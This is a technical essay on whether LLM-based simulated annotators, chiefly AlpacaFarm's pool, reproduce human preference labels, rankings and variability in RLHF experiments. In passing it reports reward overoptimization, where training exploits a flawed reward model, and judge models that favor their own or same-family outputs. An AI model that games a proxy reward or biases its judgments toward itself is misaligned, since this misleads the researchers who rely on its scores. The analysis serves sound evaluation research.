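# Validating simulated LLM annotators as stand-ins for human preference labelers

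## Simulated annotators and what they must reproduce

A simulated annotator is a language model that reads an instruction and two candidate answers and picks the better one, in place of a human rater. Researchers use such annotators to study how models learn from human preferences without paying people for every judgment. For the Stanford simulator *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted several commercial language models to act as a pool of raters and added random errors to their choices. They then checked whether experiments using this pool's labels led to the same conclusions as experiments using crowdworkers' labels.

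Simulated annotators are attractive because they save time and money. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) estimated that a simulated run of the whole process takes about 24 hours and costs $200, while collecting human feedback can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. These savings are worth little if the simulation leads researchers to choose a different method than they would have chosen with human feedback, so the simulator needs testing.

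### Learning from pairwise preferences

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that after pre-training, a language model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. AlpacaFarm fine-tunes LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 such pairs.

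After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training signal comes from comparisons. The SFT model produces two answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$, to an instruction $x$, and a rater chooses one. The label $z \in \{0,1\}$ records the choice, so $y_z$ is preferred and $y_{1-z}$ is rejected. Dubois and colleagues assume that the rater follows a hidden reward function $R(x,y)$, but they allow for chance, so the same pair can get a different label on another occasion.

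Most methods turn these labels into scores by training a reward model, a network that assigns a number $\hat R_\phi(x,y)$ to any answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{\exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_0)}{\exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_0) + \exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_1)}$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the collected labels as probable as possible. With $\Delta_j$ for the score of the preferred answer in comparison $j$ minus the score of the rejected one, this means minimizing the loss

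$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_j}\right)$$

The reward model predicts how raters will split between two answers from the difference in the answers' scores alone. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two. The model therefore learns from how often raters disagree as well as from which answer they prefer.

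Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest way to use the scores, and it leaves the SFT model unchanged. It draws *n* answers to an instruction and returns the one with the highest score; AlpacaFarm's default is 1,024. Expert iteration runs best-of-*n* during training instead, on new instructions, and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers so that it needs to generate only one answer afterward.

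Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. With $p_\theta$ for the model in training and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ for its starting point, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\hat R_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

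The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its basic quantity is a log-ratio, $\ell_\theta(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when training has made the answer $y$ more likely than it was at the start. DPO maximizes

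$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_z) - \ell_\theta(y_{1-z})]\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry comparison again, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio standing where the reward score stood.

AlpacaFarm also includes three less familiar methods. Quark sorts the model's answers by reward and trains on the top group. Binary FeedME continues fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair. Binary reward conditioning puts a marker for "preferred" or "rejected" in front of each training answer and supplies the "preferred" marker when the model is used.

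Researchers in this work compare the finished models by win-rate, the share of instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. AlpacaFarm's evaluation set has 805 instructions, and its reference model is Davinci003, an OpenAI model. A win-rate of 50% means that the judge prefers the model's answers and Davinci003's equally often.

A higher reward score does not always bring a higher win-rate. The reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of labels, and training favors whatever answers it scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The true quality of the answers improves with the score up to a point, then falls as the score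 keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labeled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it is useful.

### Judging, training and simulating

A language model that picks between two answers can serve different purposes, but most often it judges finished models. Arena, a company that ranks models by user votes, introduced automatic scores in July 2026 to give a calibrated rating while human votes come in. This kind of judge only needs to put finished systems in the right order.

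Developers also use model preferences directly as training data. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, replaces human feedback with AI feedback to make a model more helpful and harmless. Developers judge such a labeler by the quality of the resulting model, so they want it to be accurate and consistent and have no reason to reproduce the mistakes a crowdworker makes at the end of a long batch.

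A simulator has to copy human inconsistencies because it exists to predict what an experiment on human labels would show. If human inconsistency affects the outcome, a simulator without it will predict the wrong outcome. Dubois and colleagues say AlpacaFarm is meant for analyzing algorithms and their settings, not for training a good model on simulated data, so they add label noise, which Constitutional AI does not. The validation question is only about using simulators to predict the results of such experiments, but evidence about LLM judges is also relevant because a simulator must evaluate the models it has helped to train.

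Simulated human feedback predates prompted LLM annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained translation systems on simulated ratings, which they made by distorting an automatic quality score to resemble the coarse, variable and skewed ratings of real people. They wanted to know whether learning from human ratings was feasible before paying for a full user study. Five years later, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and its scores then served as the ground truth for measuring overoptimization. They warned that this synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world and left its validation to future work. A year later, AlpacaFarm ran the matching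 experiment with people.

Recent work has not always followed that example. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) simulate human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their new algorithm matches what a standard method achieves with 200,000, and they project a thousandfold gain at one million. The same simulator supplies both the training choices and the win rates. To extend the results to real people, the paper argues, plausibly but without measurements, that the simulator is far larger than the nine-billion-parameter models being trained, so its choices are complex in a way that human choices may be too. *DxHF* (2025), which concerns better interfaces for human feedback, instead uses a language model to score each text for helpfulness, and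 an adjustable parameter sets how consistently the simulated annotator picks the higher-scoring text.

### AlpacaFarm's criterion of success

Dubois and colleagues judge a simulator by comparing two rankings of training methods. Let $p_{\text{human}}$ be the human raters' preferences, $p_{\text{sim}}$ the simulated ones, and $M$ any training method, such as PPO. The researchers train $M$ on simulated preferences to get a model $M_{\text{sim}}$, which they evaluate using $p_{\text{sim}}$. They also train $M$ on human preferences to get $M_{\text{human}}$, which they evaluate using $p_{\text{human}}$. Repeating this for several methods yields two rankings, and the simulator succeeds if the two correlate well. This validation is end-to-end because it covers both training and evaluation.

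The simulated annotator $p_{\text{sim}}$ has two versions. The training annotator, $p_{\text{sim}}^{\text{ann}}$, draws on a pool of 13 simulated annotators and reverses a quarter of the labels at random. The evaluation annotator, $p_{\text{sim}}^{\text{eval}}$, uses the same pool without the reversals. For comparison, Dubois and colleagues use a single GPT-4 prompt, $p_{\text{sim}}^{\text{GPT-4}}$, whose choices hardly vary.

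Under this criterion, the methods must rank in the same order by simulated and human win-rate, but the win-rates themselves may differ by any amount. People need not like $M_{\text{sim}}$, since human raters never see that model in the comparison. The best settings for a method may also differ between simulation and training on human labels. A researcher who follows the criterion would choose a method in simulation, then collect human labels and train again.

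The requirement that the two rankings "correlate well" sets no threshold in advance, so readers must decide how close is close enough. The training labels and the judge also change together, so a disagreement between the rankings is not enough to tell whether the labels or the judge caused it. The simulated judge might misrank models that simulated training had produced faithfully, or it might correctly rank models that simulated training had distorted.

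### Labels, rankings and training curves

A simulator can be right or wrong about single labels, the ranking of methods, and training dynamics, meaning how quality changes as optimization goes on. Agreement on labels is easy to measure, but a simulator can have high agreement and still get the ranking or the dynamics wrong, or get them right despite low agreement.

Poor labels can still give good rankings, because errors unrelated to which model wrote an answer tend to cancel. Suppose people prefer model A to the reference 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time. A judge that follows them but reverses one verdict in four at random will report 55% and 50%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that some simple judging methods, including lexical matching, separated the models under test about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, despite much lower agreement with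 human verdicts. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) likewise found that language-model judges of mathematical reasoning were more dependable for ranking models than for deciding individual items.

A judge can agree with humans on almost every label and still rank systems wrongly if its errors favor one system. Suppose the human win rates are 52% for A and 48% for B, and the judge agrees with humans except on one in twenty of B's comparisons, which it wrongly awards to B. B then scores 53% and moves ahead of A. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents such errors. It reports that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and that the inflation is largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Arena found in September 2026 that judges prefer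 their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

How far this upsets rankings depends heavily on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models re-judge 4,000 comparisons that already had a human vote. They had registered in advance the common expectation that label agreement would be low but rankings would be stable. Label agreement was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the rankings were not stable. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the judges, with a median of 0.67 against a registered threshold of 0.8. Nine systems make 36 pairs, of which the best judges reversed two and the worst reversed fifteen. Han and Kim point out that in a study this small, random errors alone could have produced every one of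 these tau values. The study also covers only finished systems. A simulator faces a harder task, because its labels shape the models before its judge ranks them.

Reproducing human labels does not guarantee reproducing the results of training on them, and research on reward models explains much of this gap. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of held-out human comparisons on which they score the preferred answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the trained model; reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models. A theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows one way accuracy can mislead. Even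 if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, training can be arbitrarily slow when the scores barely differ, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also needs them to be well separated.

None of these papers tests a simulated annotator, but the lesson still applies, because agreement with human raters is the same type of measure as accuracy. In AlpacaFarm, the single-prompt GPT-4 annotator agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but training on its labels showed no overoptimization, while training on human labels did. A simulator can also rank methods correctly when each is stopped at its best point, but be wrong about where that point is or whether quality falls after it. Or it can show a peak for every method but rank the peaks in the wrong order.

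All of these comparisons take the human result as the standard, but human labels are unstable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A faithful simulator would reproduce the verdicts from before the removal. It imitates a particular group of raters working under particular instructions, so the choice of raters is part of the validation.

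## Collecting human reference labels and building the annotator pool

AlpacaFarm needs both simulated and human labels for the same material in order to compare them. Dubois and colleagues took their instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and divided 42,000 of them into four parts. They set aside 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for preference labels, and 2,000 for validation and tuning. The remaining 20,000 have no labels and supply the new instructions that methods such as PPO and expert iteration need.

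For each instruction in the preference part, the fine-tuned LLaMA model generated two answers at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators judged answers from this model to the same instructions, so differences between the two sets of labels should come from the judges.

### Recruiting and instructing the raters

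Dubois and colleagues recruited human raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To make a screening test, the paper's five student authors judged a shared set of answer pairs from an older model and kept 25 pairs on which most of them agreed. Of the 34 workers who took the test, the team hired the 16 who matched the student authors' choices more than 70% of the time.

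The guideline instructed workers to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and then to follow their own taste. They could rate either response as better or slightly better, but could not declare a tie, and they were told to use "slightly better" as rarely as possible. In one worked example from the guideline, both responses are wrong, but one is still preferred because it at least changes the right verb.

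About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", partly because some pairs differed only in punctuation or a few characters. For the training experiments, Dubois and colleagues merged the four options into two, so a reward model learns the same thing from a near-tie as from a clear win. Workers forced to choose between near-identical answers choose almost at random, so letting them answer "no difference" would reduce the human variability that the simulator has to imitate.

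Workers earned $0.25 a pair, or a median of $21 an hour. Labeling the preference set cost about $3,000, and evaluating each finished model on the 805 test instructions cost $242. Both totals equal $0.25 a pair plus 20%, presumably the platform's fee. This implies that one person judged each pair, but measuring human agreement requires several people to label the same pair.

At this rate, human labels cost about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. Labels from the simulated pool cost $12, or $6 for training data, because a random choice replaces the model's label on half of those comparisons. In the conference version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues put the cost of a whole experiment at $70 with simulated annotators and $3,150 with people, 45 times as much.

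### How independent the human reference is

Screening raters by their agreement with the authors removes careless workers, but it also removes careful ones with different tastes. The 16 who passed probably agree with one another more than the original 34 would have. A simulator fitted to their variability would then understate how much an unscreened crowd varies. The authors also wrote the simulator's prompts, so their idea of a good answer influenced both the human labels and the simulated ones.

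A later exclusion made the human reference labels depend more directly on the simulator. During the main job, Dubois and colleagues compared each worker's labels with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others, so they stopped working with that person and deleted the labels. Carelessness is the most likely explanation, since random clicking would produce 50% agreement on a two-way choice. But a careful worker whose preferences differ from GPT-4's labels could have produced the same figure. GPT-4 is also the model behind five of the thirteen simulated annotators and the single-prompt comparison case.

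Deleting those labels almost inevitably raises the measured agreement between GPT-4 and people. The effect is probably small, since one worker in 16 would supply about 6% of the labels if the work were evenly shared. Comparing the worker with other workers would have caught someone clicking at random just as well, and would have kept the human labels independent of GPT-4.

The size of the human group is unclear. Dubois and colleagues report 16 raters when they describe the experiment but 13 crowdworkers when they discuss its limitations. They lost one worker but do not account for the other two. The 13 may be a mistake, since it is also the number of simulated annotators. Either way, the reference group is small and screened, and they caution that it may not reflect broader human preferences.

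### Thirteen annotators from three models

Five of the pool's 13 annotators use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, which is also the reference model for win-rates. Dubois and colleagues wrote the prompts at different stages of the project and kept them together, so the pool does not follow a systematic design.

Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the reply format (plain text or structured data), and the number of comparisons per request. One GPT-4 prompt instructs the annotator to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. Every annotator runs at temperature 1.0, so its verdict on the same pair can change between runs.

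Several details of the pool correct for faults that are weaker or absent in people. The models often picked whichever answer came first, so the software randomizes the order. They also favored answers from their own model. Dubois and colleagues limited this problem by training all their methods on the same data, which should spread any such advantage evenly. However, four annotators still use Davinci003 to compare its own answers with a challenger's. If they favor Davinci003 equally against every challenger, all win-rates fall and the ranking stays the same.

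ChatGPT was the most difficult model to use. It was sensitive to the format of the prompt and sometimes answered that neither response was better, even when told to choose. One fix was to lower the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both". Another was to ask for a structured reply with a short explanation followed by a true-or-false verdict. The problem with GPT-4 was the cost of long prompts with worked examples. Sending up to five comparisons in one request spread that cost, and numbering every part of the request helped GPT-4 distinguish the comparisons.

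Dubois and colleagues build three simulators from these parts:

| | Training annotator | Evaluation annotator | Single-prompt GPT-4 annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci003 | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci003 | GPT-4 |
| Prompts | 13, one drawn per comparison | 13, one drawn per comparison | 1, taken from the pool |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Added label flips | 25% | None | None |
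| Use | Labels training pairs | Scores finished models | Does both jobs in the comparison experiment |

### Where the pool's variability comes from

A pool can vary because each annotator contradicts itself or because the annotators disagree with one another. Let $q_k$ be the probability that annotator $k$ prefers the second answer in a given pair, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these probabilities over the 13 annotators. The variance of a label from a randomly drawn annotator is then

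$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{k=1}^{13} q_k(1-q_k) + \frac{1}{13}\sum_{k=1}^{13}(q_k-\bar q)^2$$

The first sum measures self-contradiction, which comes from sampling at temperature 1.0. The second measures disagreement between annotators, which comes from using different models and prompts.

When Dubois and colleagues computed the agreement between every pair of annotators, the results clustered by model (GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003). Different prompts for the same model mostly produced near-copies, so the pool behaves more like three kinds of rater than thirteen. A likely reason is that the prompt changes how the question is presented, while training shapes which answers the model prefers. The models also differ in ability, so some of the variation among annotators may come from weaker models making mistakes where people would agree.

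Sampling adds little variation to a capable model's verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of a judge's verdicts from the probabilities the model assigns to each option. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes, the average standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.114, or 0.012 if the model first wrote a brief explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, an explanation reduced it from 0.331 to 0.186. AlpacaFarm's structured reply format for ChatGPT also requires an explanation, so a fix meant to make verdicts readable may have made them less variable too.

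The two sources of variability have the same effect on the reward model if the dataset holds one label per pair with no record of who gave it. Suppose every annotator in one pool chooses between the two answers in a pair at random, with equal probability, while in another pool half the annotators always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other. Both pools have $\bar q = 0.5$ and produce the same training data. A pool's $\bar q$ on each pair therefore needs to be close to the share of human raters who prefer the same answer. Matching human disagreement only on average is easier, because a pool can do so even when it disagrees on the wrong pairs.

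### Whether models can predict human disagreement

Recent tests suggest that models are poor at predicting which items people disagree on, especially in chatbot preference data. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 8 to 671 billion parameters on data with several human labels per item. If a share $p$ of people give an item a positive label, the variance of their labels is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when they split evenly. The paper correlated this variance with the variance that a model predicts.

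Asking a model directly what share of people would choose each label produced correlations as high as 0.46 on a hate-speech dataset. The closest of the tested datasets to AlpacaFarm's task was HelpSteer2, which records preferences between chatbot responses. There the best correlation was 0.23, and averages over model sizes ran from about 0.10 to 0.18. The models could predict only weakly which chatbot comparisons would divide people.

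Asking a model what share of people would choose each label gave a better variance correlation than sampling in 95% of Ni and colleagues' 120 matched settings, but sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. To sample, they asked ten times for the most likely human label and used the frequency of each answer as the prediction. AlpacaFarm also gets its within-annotator variability by sampling, although its prompts ask for a preference rather than a guess about other people.

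Their results on divided items are weaker still. Ni and colleagues selected 200 HelpSteer2 comparisons on which at least two raters dissented and the minority made up between a third and half of the group. The best prompted model's estimate of the human share was off by 0.18 on average. Under their definition of error, always guessing 50% would have been more accurate, since that guess can be off by at most 0.17 on any of these items and is off by only 0.10 on a three-to-two split.

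Models trained to reason toward checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on these divided items, and did better in only 18% of matched settings across all the datasets. In a small set of examples that Ni and colleagues read closely, the reasoning models mostly used the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary models took differences in background into account. Asking an ordinary model for a brief chain of reasoning helped, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The tests used the DeepSeek-R1 family, and newer reasoning models may behave differently, but a builder would still need to check that before filling a pool with them.

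Other datasets show the same weakness where raters differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Language models, reward models and prompted judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the overall quality was similar. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and an LLM judge's binary verdicts scored 0.93 where all five agreed and 0.80 where only a majority did. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a three-to-two majority is an unreliable label for any judge to match. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the problem in emotion labeling and proposes calibration to bring the model's distribution closer to the human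 one.

### Mixed models, personas and fitted raters

A builder today can mix models, as AlpacaFarm did, but the main doubt is whether current models differ enough. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real diversity, because different models often produce similar text. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that evidence. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the 0.8 threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity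 remained. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the models are homogeneous.

Their dispute is about what models write, but two models that write alike may still judge differently. Han and Kim's five judges ranked the same systems quite differently, so mixing models can still add variety. That variety is useful only if the models disagree on the pairs where people disagree. Adding a judge that is simply worse will create disagreement where people have none.

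Personas are a cheaper way to vary a single model. The prompt describes a person, usually by age, gender, origin or similar traits, and asks the model to answer as that person would. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) drew on prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they differ in how they assign the role and signal the person's demographics. A builder therefore has to choose the wording of the prompt as well as the personas.

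In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), Sarumi, Welch and colleagues tested whether LLM personas disagree as real annotators do. They gave Llama2-13B descriptions of the people who had labeled two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, the six human annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The six individual personas reached 0.81 at temperature 0 and 0.58 at temperature 0.8. On abusive conversations with chatbots, the personas agreed more than people did at low temperature and about as much at 0.8 (0.60 against 0.65).

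The personas also failed to match the people they described. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight human annotators most resembled one persona, the eighth most resembled another, and none resembled the other six. These results come from abuse labeling with Llama2-13B, an old model, so the numbers may not hold for preference labeling or newer models. But they show that using varied personas does not guarantee varied judgments.

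Evidence from other tasks is no more encouraging. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that personas work better where people mostly agree than where opinions diverge, which is where a simulator most needs them. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reviews attempts to predict individual judgments and suggests why they often fail. Estimating a group's average opinion is fairly easy, but imitating individuals means reproducing the spread of opinion within the group. A pool of demographic personas could match every group's average and still show too little variation within each group.

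Fitting a model to each rater's past labels avoids guessing from demographics. *From Fallback to Frontline* reports that Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to imitate individual annotators and found that demographic traits were not enough to predict their labels. This suggests that a rater's own labels carry information that a demographic description lacks. If all 16 AlpacaFarm workers had labeled equal shares of the preference set, each would have supplied about 625 labels for such a model. A simulated annotator fitted this way would reproduce that worker's habits and would provide little evidence about people outside the group.

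A builder can instead fit one model to the share of raters who chose each answer. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models this way, which beat the best prompted models on several datasets. On the divided HelpSteer2 comparisons, their average errors were 0.09 and 0.11, about what a constant guess of 50% would achieve, against 0.18 for the best prompted model. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, their predicted variance had almost no correlation with the human variance (0.00 and 0.02), so they had probably learned to predict moderate disagreement everywhere.

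Fitting shares also takes thousands of items with repeated labels. At AlpacaFarm's rates, five labels on each of 2,000 pairs would cost $3,000, as much as its whole preference set. That expense makes sense for a simulator that many researchers will reuse, but for a single experiment, collecting the human labels and training on them would be simpler.

Ni and colleagues' comparison of stated shares with sampling suggests a cheaper option, in which a builder asks a model what share of raters would prefer each answer, then draws the label at random with that probability. This would give each pair its own level of disagreement without extra human labels for training. But the correlations on HelpSteer2 were low, so much of this disagreement would still fall on the wrong pairs. The builder would need repeated human labels on at least a sample of comparisons to measure the error.

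## Checking agreement, bias and variability against human raters

The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare its labels with human labels on the same answer pairs. One human label per pair is not enough, because people disagree and a mismatch may be the person's mistake. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared simulated labels with the majority of three or four human labels on each pair.

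### Agreement with a human majority

AlpacaFarm's evaluation annotator agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs. A fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. By this measure, the simulator is about as good as another crowdworker, and the best single GPT-4 prompt is slightly better, at 68%.

A simulator's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other, since 65% would be poor on a task where people nearly always agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows that the two move closely together across 14 replicated studies in which people coded texts for a concept. In the half with higher human reliability, which averaged 0.61, all models but the oldest agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other half, human reliability averaged 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. These results suggest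 that no fixed pass mark for agreement would suit every task, although the studies did not collect preferences between answers.

Reversing a quarter of the training annotator's labels should lower its agreement with people from 65% to 57.5% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%). Dubois and colleagues argue that this does not make it less faithful, because the flips favor neither answer and leave the underlying preference unchanged. If they are right, a simulator can imitate people better while agreeing with them less often.

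### How equal agreement can hide different errors

A simplified example shows what the agreement figures leave open. Assume that every pair has one answer that the population favors, and that each person independently picks it with probability 0.75. The majority of three people is then the population's favorite with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

A held-out person agrees with that majority if both pick the favorite or both miss it. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16, or about 67%, which is close to the 66% that Dubois and colleagues measured.

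Suppose a deterministic annotator, which always gives the same pair the same label, agrees with the majority of three people 65% of the time. If $a$ is the share of pairs on which it picks the favorite, then $0.84a + 0.16(1-a) = 0.65$, so $a$ is about 0.72. The annotator contradicts the population's preference on about 28% of pairs, and it does so every time it labels them.

The deterministic annotator fails to pick the response most people prefer on 28% of pairs, and a single person fails on 25%. Different people make this error on different pairs, so taking the majority label of nine people reduces the error to 5%. The deterministic annotator gives the same label every time, so collecting nine labels from it leaves the error at 28%.

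The 28% figure depends on all pairs being equally hard. At the opposite extreme, people might be unanimous on 32% of pairs and choose at random on the other 68%. A held-out person would still agree with the majority 66% of the time. But every annotator would score 50% on the random pairs, so a deterministic annotator with 65% agreement would contradict a real human preference on only about 1% of all pairs.

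AlpacaFarm's agreement figures are consistent with both cases. Telling the cases apart requires many labels on each pair. Ten people would all agree on about 6% of pairs in the first case and 32% in the second. With only three people, those shares would be 44% and 49%, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample.

### Bias and variance

Dubois and colleagues also measured what they call bias and variance. For bias, they counted how often the majority of four simulated labels differed from the majority of four human labels. For variance, they counted how often one held-out label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

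| | Agreement with majority of three people | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 66% | about 0.35 | 0 by definition |
| Evaluation annotator | 65% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Training annotator | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Single GPT-4 prompts | 65%, best 68% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Human variance is the rate at which a person disagrees with the majority, so 66% held-out agreement means a variance of 0.34. The evaluation annotator varies less than people do, and the training annotator varies more. Every individual annotator in the pool had a variance below 0.2, so much of the pool's 0.26 comes from mixing them.

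The single-prompt GPT-4 annotator runs at temperature 0, so sampling cannot explain its remaining variability of 0.10. The random order of the two answers and the other comparisons in the same request are more likely causes.

The variance figures are consistent with each other. If all pairs are equally hard, a variance of 0.26 means that each label matches the pool's usual choice about 80% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this to 65%, which implies the variance of 0.43 that Dubois and colleagues report. By the same calculation, flipping about one label in nine would have matched the human variance, but they chose the higher rate for its effect on training.

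The bias figures are harder to interpret. People score zero only because their majority is the standard. A second group of four people would differ from the first on 26% of pairs in the equal-difficulty example, and on 34% if people choose at random on most pairs. The simulators' 0.33 to 0.38 should be compared with those rates, not with zero.

The training annotator uses the same pool as the evaluation annotator, with random errors added, yet its bias is 0.03 lower. Random errors should move a majority of four away from the human majority, so this difference is probably sampling error. Other differences of that size in the bias column may be too.

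Surprisingly, combining the pool's labels did not increase agreement with human raters. A single label from the evaluation annotator matched the human majority on 65% of pairs, while the majority vote of four labels matched it on 62%. If the errors were random, voting would have canceled some of them and raised agreement. Either many of the pool's errors are systematic, or most of its disagreement with people is on pairs that have no clear favorite.

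Newer models still show low variability. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports judgments of 150 pairs of machine-generated research ideas, with ties allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of pairs, compared with 44% for two people and 64% or 65% for a person and a model. Raters rarely chose opposite sides in any combination, so most of the human disagreement came from one person declaring a tie where the other chose a side. AlpacaFarm's forced choice would turn such ties into near-random labels.

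Repeated labels are enough to measure how far a simulator is from matching the human split on each pair. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the second answer in a pair, and $q$ the probability that the simulator does. Let $A_{HH}$ be how often two people agree, $A_{SS}$ how often two simulated labels agree, and $A_{HS}$ how often a person and a simulated label agree, all averaged over pairs. Two independent labels agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and it follows that

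$$\text{average of } (p-q)^2 = \frac{A_{HH} + A_{SS}}{2} - A_{HS}$$

The result is zero only if the simulator matches the human split on every pair, and two human and two simulated labels per pair are enough to estimate it. In the equal-difficulty example, two people agree 62.5% of the time, the deterministic annotator always agrees with itself, and it agrees with a person 61% of the time. The average squared gap is then 0.20, or a typical gap of 0.45 between $p$ and $q$. This gap shows the missing variability, which was not visible in the 65% agreement.

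### Shared tastes and the simulator's own habits

A simulator might agree with people as often as people agree with each other, but still reward different styles. Dubois and colleagues checked this for length and lists. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulator 64%. People preferred an answer containing a list 69% of the time and the simulator 63%. The researchers conclude that models trained on either kind of label will probably develop similar habits.

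Matching overall rates is a weak test because two raters with similar rates can still choose differently on the same pairs. If they choose the longer answer on 62% and 64% of pairs, they could agree on anywhere from 26% to 98% of them. A stricter check would compare their choices pair by pair, separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it isn't. The six-point gap on lists is also large enough to matter for a method that learns to write more lists.

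Randomizing the order of the two answers turns a simulated annotator's bias toward the first one into variance. An annotator that always picked the first answer would agree with people half the time, the same as choosing at random. Some of the variability in the pool's labels may therefore come from answer order, even where people clearly prefer one answer.

Detecting a model's preference for its own text requires comparing human and simulated verdicts on answers from different models. The preference cannot show up when both answers come from the same model, as they do in AlpacaFarm's training pairs. Randomizing the order of the answers does not correct for it.

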